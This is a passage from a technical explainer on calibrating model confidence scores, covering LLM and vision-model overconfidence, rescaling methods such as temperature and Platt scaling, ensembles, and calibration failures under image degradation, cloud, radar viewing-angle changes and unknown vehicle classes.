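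Post-training can also make a model's answers more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat version more than those of its base version. Two operators who ask the same question in different words may therefore get different answers.

The effect of post-training on stated confidence is less clear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites tests in which the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure computed from the logits separated right answers from wrong ones much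 better. These findings are compatible because the first concerns calibration and the second concerns discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Large models in 2026

Large commercial models differ widely on tests of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option multiple-choice questions. Some concerned physical puzzles or exact arithmetic, and others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105.

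Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, had the worst Brier score, 0.367, and did worse than Google's previous generation. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the ranking does not measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

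*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On tasks with clean evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. The margin of error for 123 answers is about 7 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

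Confidence can be much further off when a model predicts whether it will succeed at a hard task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems that qualified was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. It did better on the problems it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75% and 5 of the other 70 (AUROC 0.71). The forecasts were therefore somewhat useful for deciding which problems to try first, although nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Part of the gap between forecasts and results came from the selection, because problems chosen for their high forecasts will include many that the model overrated.

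### Two small models and dark images

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured two models' stated and internal confidence in the same answers while degrading the images. The models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, have about 2 billion parameters each and can run on one modest graphics card. Ferdous showed them 100 photographs of food and asked them to choose the right name for each from four options.

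The six degradations were JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking and re-enlarging the image, each at three levels of severity. Including the clean images, there were 19 conditions. Two models each gave 100 answers per condition, for a total of 3,800 predictions. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. This was not far from its accuracy in most of them, because accuracy was at least 87% under five of the six degradations. In low light, however, accuracy fell from 99% on clean images to 92% at the middle level and 22% at the most severe, where Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Random guessing would achieve about 22%, but average stated confidence was still 87%. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of confidence, where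 "strong" means the highest level of a degradation.

| Condition (Qwen2-VL) | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong rotation | 99% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Strong compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong shrinking | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
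| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence detected errors well until the light became very poor. Its AUROC then fell to 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance. Average internal confidence fell by only 6 points while accuracy fell by 77, so it would not have warned an operator either.

SmolVLM rarely gave a confidence score. In a short trial with three prompts, only one of five attempts produced a usable number, and in the others the model just named the dish. Its internal confidence separated right from wrong answers less reliably than Qwen2-VL's, and in several conditions was indistinguishable from chance. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC of its internal confidence was 0.54.

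In a separate run, Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, fitting the constant on clean images. The model was slightly underconfident on those images, with scores of about 90% and accuracy of 99%. The fitted constant of 0.5 therefore raised the scores, and the ECE on clean images fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction worsened the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. If the correction treats each score as odds of being right, dividing by 0.5 squares the odds, which raises a score of 87% to about 98% while accuracy remains 22%.

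The collapse in low light occurred in both models and is far too large to be chance, even with 100 cases per condition. The comparison between stated and internal confidence is less certain. At 99% accuracy there is one error in 100 cases, so an AUROC of 0.92 on clean images shows only where that error ranked. Ferdous names four conditions in which the intervals for the two kinds of confidence do not overlap, but at least three of those conditions have just one error. Internal confidence also does better in the conditions with 5 to 13 errors, which are better evidence, but the intervals there are wide.

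Ferdous tested only images of food, degraded them with software, and used only one prompt per model to ask for confidence. Larger models may behave differently. In a 2025 study that Ferdous cites, Borszukovszki and colleagues found that three commercial models, including GPT-4 Vision, also stayed overconfident as images got worse, but they could not measure internal confidence because the companies did not provide token probabilities. For systems that may have to work in the dark, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, because a threshold on either kind of confidence would have let most of the wrong answers through.

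## How can the scores be corrected, and how well does that work in familiar conditions?

A developer can often correct overconfident scores without changing the network, by passing them through a formula. The developer fits the formula on a held-out set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training, and then tests the result on cases used for neither training nor fitting.

### Temperature scaling

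Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T, called the temperature, before softmax:

$$\hat q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top score is 94% at T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. At T = 2, the logits are halved to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top score falls to 74%. Temperatures below 1 raise the top score. The predicted label and the accuracy stay the same because the logits keep their order.

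To choose T, the developer runs the finished network on the held-out set and searches for the value that gives the lowest average log loss. Suppose that 100 held-out vehicles all have the logits above, and that the first class is right for 74 of them, the second for 16 and the third for 10. The average log loss is 0.95 at T = 1, 0.75 at T = 2 and 0.78 at T = 3. The search therefore picks T = 2, where the first class's score of 74% matches how often it is right. In a real held-out set the logits vary from image to image, and the search picks the single T that gives the lowest average loss across all of them. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second.

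*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes an even simpler rule, adjusting T until the average score equals the accuracy on the held-out set. In eight tests on images, the two rules gave similar temperatures and nearly the same ECE. The simpler rule also makes it easy to see how much data is needed, because T can be no better than the accuracy estimate used to set it. At 90% accuracy, that estimate has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points with 500 independent cases and less than 1 point with 5,000.

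A single constant moves all the scores in the same direction, so it cannot help much if some are too high and others too low. This may be why the ECE of RepVGG-A2, one of the networks that Clarté and colleagues tested, fell only from 5.3 to 4.6 points, with a fitted temperature of 1.07. In a yes-or-no problem, temperature scaling also leaves a score of 50% at 50%, however often those predictions are right. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling failed on models built from decision trees, which predicted whether telephone customers would leave. Their scores had two separate peaks, and a more flexible method, isotonic regression, worked best for four of the five models.

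### More flexible corrections

**Platt scaling** is an older method for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is a tank. It turns the model's logit z into a probability with two fitted constants, a and b:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The constant b shifts all the scores up or down, which temperature scaling cannot do. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, a logit of 2 gives 69% instead of 88%. Fitting only two constants takes little data and rarely overfits to chance patterns in the held-out set. But the curve always has the same S shape, so more data won't help if the errors follow a different shape.

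**Histogram binning** sorts the held-out outputs into bins by score and replaces each new score with the accuracy of its bin. With the 1,000 vehicles used earlier to calculate the ECE, any new score between 80% and 100% would become 85%, so the operator could no longer tell a 94% from an 81%. Each bin also needs enough cases, because chance errors in its measured accuracy carry over into the corrected scores. If 500 cases fall evenly into ten bins, the margin of error for a bin with 90% accuracy is about 8 percentage points.

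**Isotonic regression** sets the bin boundaries from the data, while ensuring that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected score. It sorts the held-out outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scored group has the higher accuracy. Suppose five outputs have scores of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and only the second is wrong. The first two merge into a group with 50% accuracy, and the other three form a group with 100%. The display would then show "100%" for any score of 80% or more, based on only three cases. Larger held-out sets make this less likely, but it can still happen at the ends of the scale.

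**Vector scaling** extends Platt scaling to several classes by giving each class its own multiplier and shift. It can correct a model that is overconfident about tanks but not about trucks, and it can change the label the model predicts. Four classes need eight constants and 1,000 classes need 2,000. The constants for a class with only a dozen held-out examples will be unreliable. **Matrix scaling** lets every logit affect every class. With 100 classes it has 10,100 constants, about twice the number of images Guo and colleagues held out to fit them.

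All of these methods except matrix scaling reduced the ECE in most of the tests that Guo and colleagues ran in 2017. The table gives the ECE in points for some of their networks.

| Images (network) | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (110-layer ResNet) | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (110-layer ResNet) | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
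| ImageNet (152-layer ResNet) | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | no solution found |
| 196 kinds of car (50-layer ResNet) | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.5 |

Vector scaling did no better than temperature scaling because its fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class. Guo and colleagues concluded that the networks' overconfidence was a simple error that one number could largely correct. Histogram binning did slightly better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and the cars dataset, but it tended to change predicted labels and reduce accuracy.

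### The 2026 comparison

A much larger test supports part of that conclusion. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. In 20 image experiments, which included newer vision transformers, temperature scaling cut the ECE by 8.6 points on average. On ImageNet, with eight models, it cut the ECE by 3.2 points.

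More flexible formulas can do better than temperature scaling if their constants are kept in check. The best method for several classes was a form of matrix scaling with penalties that keep its constants small unless there is enough data to justify larger ones. In the 20 image experiments, it cut the ECE by 8.9 points, only slightly more than temperature scaling, but it improved the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling. Without such penalties, matrix scaling made the ECE 4.2 points worse. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off in yes-or-no problems, where a formula with three constants beat simpler ones only when the held-out set was large enough.

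Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by Brier score because the ECE can make a harmful correction look good. In 832 experiments with yes-or-no predictions on tabular data, histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin reduced the ECE more than any other method but had the worst Brier score. On ImageNet, the same method reduced the ECE by 2.8 points and accuracy by 74 points, probably because it corrected each of the 1,000 classes separately, with about ten bins per class. The top bin for "tank" then holds a tenth of all images, of which at most one in 100 shows a tank. Each image falls into the top bin of about 100 classes on average, and its corrected scores for those classes are almost tied. A supplier who reports a lower ECE after correction should therefore also report accuracy and the Brier score before and after.

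The benefit also depends on how poorly calibrated the original scores were. For recent models that sort tabular data into several classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE by only 0.1 points on average, and many other corrections made the Brier score worse. A developer should measure calibration first and correct the scores only if they are clearly miscalibrated.

A buyer can make these corrections without access to the logits. Berta and colleagues fitted all the methods to the models' probabilities, using their logarithms in place of logits. For temperature scaling, the results were practically identical to those from logits. If the software shows only the top score, a buyer can still apply Platt scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression to it.

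In all these experiments, the held-out cases resembled the test cases. A correction fitted in one set of conditions can fail in others, as it did with the dark images in the previous section.

### What rescaling cannot do

Rescaling cannot add information about which outputs are wrong, because it uses only the scores that the model has already produced. For example, lowering the scores of model C in the first section from 99% to 90% and from 80% to 50% turns it into model B, which is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC stays at 0.74. The five wrong labels among the 50 highest-scored vehicles still have the same score as the 45 right ones, so rescaling cannot separate them.

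Berta and colleagues state that no formula applied to a model's probabilities can reduce the refinement error, the part of the Brier score that would remain after perfect calibration. This error stays the same if the formula always gives different results for different probabilities, and it can rise if the formula merges scores, as histogram binning does.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can still change which of two images has the higher top score. An image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 scores 91% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 2. One with logits of 2.2, 0 and −10 scores 90% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 2, so it now has the higher score. The AUROC of the displayed score may therefore rise or fall a little. The order can change because how far the top score falls depends on the shares of the other classes, which the model had already computed but the display did not show.

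### When human annotators disagree

A correction also depends on the labels used to fit it. In many image datasets, people assign the labels, and the dataset keeps only one for each image. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) tests what happens when people disagree about the label, using two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its items are ones on which people often disagree.

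Dogah tested three image networks on the photographs and three language models on each of the two parts of ChaosNLI, and repeated each of these nine combinations three times. For each combination, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels, in the usual way, and a second to the full spread of human answers on half of the test items. Dogah then compared the two on the other half, using a Brier score that measures the distance between the probability the model gave each answer and the share of people who chose it.

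| Test | Brier score, fitted to single labels | Brier score, fitted to all human answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.003 |
| Sentences, first part, BERT-large | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.053 |
| Sentences, second part, DistilBERT | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.134 |

The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine combinations, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentences. The better temperature was always higher, by about 30% for photographs and by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for sentences. Isotonic regression left similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

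The second temperature was likely to do better, since Dogah chose it to do well on the same measure and the same kind of items. The size of the gaps is more informative. After ordinary temperature scaling, DistilBERT still had an ECE of 24 points on the second part of ChaosNLI, and the higher temperature reduced this to 4 points. Disagreement may not explain all of this gap, because the items were probably harder than those used to fit the ordinary temperature, which would make the scores too high even if everyone agreed on the answers. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters.

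For vehicle recognition, the result matters most when the labels come from a majority vote. If 60% of analysts call each of ten blurred images a tank, a majority vote labels all ten "tank", and the fitting procedure pushes their scores towards 100%. If only six of the images really show tanks, labels from confirmed ground reports would push the scores towards 60%. One label per image is therefore good enough if it records the confirmed fact. If only the analysts' opinions are available, a developer should keep all of them instead of the majority answer.

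### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble runs several networks on the same image, so it can add information that rescaling cannot. The developer trains the same design several times, with different random starting values and a different order of training examples each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) explain in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that an ensemble works best when its networks make different mistakes.

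Disagreement between the networks lowers the averaged score. If three networks give "tank" 94%, 90% and 30%, and the third gives "truck" 65%, the ensemble's output is "tank, 71%", although the networks' own top scores (94%, 90% and 65%) average 83%. The ensemble's score cannot exceed the average of the top scores, and it equals that average only when all the networks have the same top label.

This helps if the networks are overconfident but can do harm if they are already calibrated. Suppose each network is right 80% of the time and has an average score of 80%. If the ensemble is right 83% of the time and disagreement has lowered its average score to 76%, it is underconfident by 7 points. Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the networks and the ensemble all had average scores equal to their accuracy, the ensemble could be no more accurate than its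 average member. Since ensembles usually are more accurate, calibrating each network separately tends to leave the ensemble underconfident.

The developer should therefore fit a temperature to the ensemble as a whole. For a Wide ResNet ensemble on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales cut the ECE from 3.2 to 1.8 points by rescaling the averaged probabilities. For an ensemble of the much older LeNet, the ECE fell from 11.6 to 2.2 points. The ECE of one DenseNet ensemble was already 1.6 points and did not improve. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble generally worked as well as or better than fitting one to each network. Fitting a temperature to the whole ensemble requires held-out images that none of the networks trained on.

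Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout it stays on. The software runs the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that this averaging, too, gave more underconfident scores than a single network, so the averaged scores may need their own temperature.

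### Label smoothing and the cost of each method

Label smoothing lowers the target score for the right class during training. With a smoothing factor of 0.05 and four classes, the usual formula sets the target at 96.25% for the right class and 1.25% for each of the others. Raising the right class's score above its target increases the training loss, so training no longer pushes the scores towards 100%.

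Label smoothing gave mixed results when Xie and colleagues used it to train a 50-layer ResNet, with a smoothing factor of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 9.2 to 4.0 points on CIFAR-100 but rose from 3.4 to 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing sets the same target for clear and ambiguous images, although clear images deserve higher scores. Xie and colleagues proposed a different method. It saves a copy of the network from early in training, when it is better calibrated, and penalises the final network if its predictions move too far from the copy's. This reduced the ECE to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They did not compare these results with temperature scaling, so the results do not show whether retraining is worth the extra effort.

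How much memory and computing time these methods use matters on a drone or vehicle with a small computer. For example, a network might occupy 100 megabytes and take 30 milliseconds per video frame, on a computer that can run only one network at a time.

| Method | Training runs | Memory | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 100 MB | 30 ms |
| Label smoothing | 1 | 100 MB | 30 ms |
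| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 1 | 100 MB | 600 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 5 | 500 MB | 150 ms |

A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 8 metres in 600 milliseconds. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computing time if only the last layers use dropout, because the software then repeats only those layers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also describe ensembles that need less computing because their members share most of their parameters. Temperature scaling adds almost no computing time and works on a network that someone else has trained, while label smoothing requires control over the training.

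## What happens to the scores when conditions differ from the training data?

Developers fit these corrections to held-out images that resemble the training images, but the images an operator sees may differ. Haze can blur the view, tanks can be much rarer on the road than in the test data, and a farm tractor, which the model has no class for, can drive past. These changes break calibration in different ways and need different remedies.

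### Inputs, frequencies and unknown classes

**Degraded or different inputs.** Deshmukh and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the inputs but not in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Fog, for example, changes how a tank looks, but the correct label is still "tank". A new sensor, poor light or an unusual viewing angle can also change the inputs this way. The network computes its logits from patterns it learned on other images. When fog hides some of those patterns, the network mislabels more images, but its top softmax score does not necessarily fall at the same rate. If outputs scored 92% are right 92% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, a temperature fitted in clear weather cannot correct the difference. Fog can also stop an object detector from proposing a box at all, and adjusting the scores afterwards cannot recover the missed object.

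**Changed class frequencies.** Suppose a model says how likely each object is to be a target, and a tester checks it on equal numbers of targets and other objects. The model gives a score of 90% to 9% of the targets and 1% of the other objects. That score is calibrated in the test, but not on a road where one object in a hundred is a target.

| | Targets scored 90% | Other objects scored 90% | Share that are targets |
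|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 1,000 targets, 1,000 others | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Road: 100 targets, 9,900 others | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

The true figure drops to about 8% only because there are so many more objects that can cause a false alarm. If π is the share of targets, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

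The old odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1/99 gives 1 to 11, or an 8.3% chance. On this road an object needs an original score of 99.9% to have a 90% chance of being a target, and testers can rarely check scores that close to 100%.

This is the easiest of the three changes to correct, because the formula lowers every logit by the same amount, here about 4.6. Platt scaling can do that, but temperature scaling cannot. The correction depends on knowing how common targets are, though. The corrected score is 16% if one object in 50 is a target, but 4% if one in 200 is. The formula also assumes that targets and other objects look the way they did in the test.

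A model trained only on tanks, troop carriers, trucks and cars will mislabel every tractor, so even 25%, the lowest score it can give its chosen label, is too high for a tractor. Suppose 100 outputs have a score of 90%, and 20 of them are for objects whose classes were not in the training data. If 90% of the other 80 labels are right, the model has 72 correct labels out of 100, so its accuracy is 72%. Adjusting the frequencies of the known classes will not help, because the right label is not among them.

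### The first large test

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration methods on data that differ from the training data. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased.

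Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on slightly distorted images. The error rose significantly as the distortion grew, though temperature scaling was still better than no correction. Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE at the stronger levels of distortion. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. A likely reason is that separately trained networks disagree more on distorted images, which lowers their averaged score.

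In a smaller experiment, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways. The method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits had by far the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. When they gave the networks images from a different dataset, most methods produced high confidence scores.

### Satellite and aerial images under cloud

The 2019 networks were small, and each had learned from one dataset. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with 16 image encoders, most of them recent. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which a small final layer then uses to choose a class. Eight encoders had first trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last used random filters, as a baseline. Lehmann and colleagues trained only the final layer, on four datasets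 with one label per image.

They then added simulated cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at the first level and all of them at the fifth. The table shows average accuracy for all 16 encoders and average ECE, in points, for the two pretrained groups.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, pretrained on satellite or aerial images | ECE, pretrained on photographs |
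|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 40 | 24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 56 | 39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 69 | 43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 17 | 7 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 33 | 19 |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence, so adding it to the accuracy gives an estimate of the average score. Under the heaviest cloud, that estimate is roughly 65%, although only 15% of the labels were right.

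Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as a developer without cloudy examples would have to. At the third cloud level, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on photographs. The scores on clean images had needed little correction, so the fitted temperatures changed the scores little. For Swin-Tiny, a small encoder that had been the best calibrated under cloud, temperature scaling raised the ECE from about 0.09 to 0.16. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its scores on cloudy images too.

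Ensembles of five final layers helped a little. At the third cloud level, they lowered the average ECE of the 15 encoders tested this way by 2.4 points, to about 30 points, with improvements for 11 of the 15. This is a weaker test of ensembles than that of Ovadia and colleagues, because all five layers used the same encoder. If the encoder turns a cloudy harbour into numbers typical of a snowfield, all five layers will probably make the same mistake. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from 3.6 to 10.8 points on clean images.

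A common safeguard is to show only outputs above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. Lehmann and colleagues found that such a rule let nearly every output through under the heaviest cloud. They also tried withholding the 10% of outputs with the lowest scores, but the gain in accuracy shrank to about zero under the same conditions. This is partly because, when only 15% of labels are right, even a perfect choice of which 10% to withhold raises accuracy only to about 17%.

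A fairer measure compares ranking the labels by score with ranking them perfectly, at every possible threshold. Ranking by score raised the error rate by an average of 4 points on clean images and 19 points at the third cloud level. Ranking at random would have raised it by roughly 35 points at that level's accuracy, so the scores still carried some information about which labels were wrong, though much less than on clean images.

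The clouds in these tests were simulated. An operator looking at a completely white image would not need a score to distrust the label, so the third level, with partial cloud, is more worrying. Lehmann and colleagues also did not test whether retraining the whole encoder for a task helps.

Developers of models for satellite and aerial images have rarely checked whether the models' confidence scores are calibrated. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that presented such models, and none reported an expected calibration error, a reliability diagram or a Brier score. Wherever the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to the camera or sensor.

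### Radar target recognition

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, so it avoids some of these problems, but it is sensitive to viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

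Most research on recognising vehicles in these images uses MSTAR, a public collection that two US defence research bodies released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. In the standard test, the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) is 17° for the training images and 15° for the test images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compared published methods and found average accuracies of 96.5% and 99.1% in the two most common versions of this test.

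The vehicle accounts for only part of that success. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that reached 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR. Shaya then blanked out the center of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again. It still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own background, which appears in both the training and test images.

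Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. The table compares results from both collections.

| Collection | Change from training to test | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 3 vehicle types | 17° to 30° | 98.2% | Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf |
| MSTAR, 3 vehicle types | 17° to 45° | 76.3% | Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf |
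| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 15° from the nearest training angle | 57% | Shaya |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 30° from the nearest training angle | 39% | Shaya |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 45° from the nearest training angle | 26% | Shaya |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | Simple scenes to cluttered ones | 22.8% | Shaya |

The MSTAR figures look better partly because choosing among three vehicles is much easier than choosing among 40. Shaya also used only 230 training images per type in the angle tests. Networks trained at one angle still classified 83% to 89% of new images from that angle correctly, so most of the loss came from the change of angle. In the scene test, accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes. Removing the background from the cluttered scenes raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

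These figures all measure accuracy. To stay calibrated in the cluttered scenes, the network's average score would have to fall from about 97% to 23%, and Shaya does not report whether it did. Little has been published on whether radar classifiers stay calibrated when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues reviewed about 260 contributions, and their list of commonly used measures includes accuracy, false alarm rate and average precision but no measure of calibration. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared methods by accuracy alone. A supplier who quotes 99% accuracy on MSTAR has therefore not shown that a radar classifier's confidence scores are calibrated, even in standard conditions.

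### Tests with unknown classes

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, measured how unknown classes affect calibration. They trained a ResNet on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. The correct answer for the other four was "unknown", which the network gave whenever its top score fell below a threshold.

| Test | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
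|---|---|---|
| All ten classes known | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Six known, four unknown | 34.6 | 23.0 |

OpenMax, a method designed to recognise unknown classes, raised accuracy from 60% to 63%, but its ECE was still 19.7 points after temperature scaling. On photographs of house numbers, the network was accurate and already well calibrated on known digits, but unknown digits raised the ECE to 22.0 points, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 20.4. This test is severe because four classes in ten were unknown, and a drone crew might meet unfamiliar vehicles much less often. Still, Lyu and colleagues show that scores almost perfectly calibrated on known classes can have an ECE above 20 points when unknown classes appear.

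For radar, the closest evidence concerns whether scores separate known vehicles from unknown ones. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2023) trained classifiers on seven MSTAR vehicles and tested whether the other three got lower scores. With 25 labelled images per vehicle, the AUROC was 0.82, meaning that a known vehicle scored higher than an unknown one about four times in five. With five images per vehicle, the AUROC was 0.64.

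The same classifier did much worse on images that were not radar images. Random noise scored higher than a known vehicle 79% of the time, and handwritten digits did so 78% of the time. Inkawhich then added about 100,000 unrelated radar images, mostly of ships, to the training data and trained the classifier to give all seven classes equal scores on them. This nearly solved the problem for noise (AUROC 0.995) and digits (0.96), but the AUROC for unknown vehicles rose only from 0.82 to 0.84. Hein and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs.

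### Do larger models and broader training data solve the problem?

These tests may have used models with too little training. A model already trained on fog, many angles and hundreds of vehicle types will encounter fewer unfamiliar conditions. Some of the evidence supports this. Inkawhich trained an encoder on the ship images, without labels, then used it to classify all ten MSTAR vehicles from 25 examples each. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for the best network trained from scratch. In a test with four vehicles at 30°, it was 82% compared with 76%.

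Broad pretraining can also affect calibration. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had a lower average ECE than those pretrained on satellite or aerial images in all 15 combinations of corruption and level. This may be because developers often blur photographs and change their colours during training, but do so less with satellite images. The two groups of encoders also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. It is still evidence against assuming that a model will have more trustworthy scores if it was pretrained on the kind of imagery it will be used on.

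Other results suggest that broader training data helps only when it includes the condition in question. SARATR-X, an encoder pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than Shaya's first network, which was pretrained on photographs. It was right on 79% of MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, but on only 17% of full images of the cluttered scenes in ATRNet-STAR. Shaya also spread a fixed number of training images over one, two or three angles. At 15° from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 58%, 57.5% and 56% respectively, so variety alone did not help. A developer with more images could cover every angle, but that would remove the gap in the training data rather than make the model robust to it.

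Adding training images at the test angle for only some vehicle types can lower accuracy on the rest. At a gap of 45°, accuracy on a few types without such images was 9.0% when the other types had them and 22.4% when no type did. In the first case, the network assigned most images of those few types to types it had trained on at that angle. If an army has many radar images of its own vehicles from every angle but only a few of the enemy's, its classifier could therefore label enemy vehicles as friendly.

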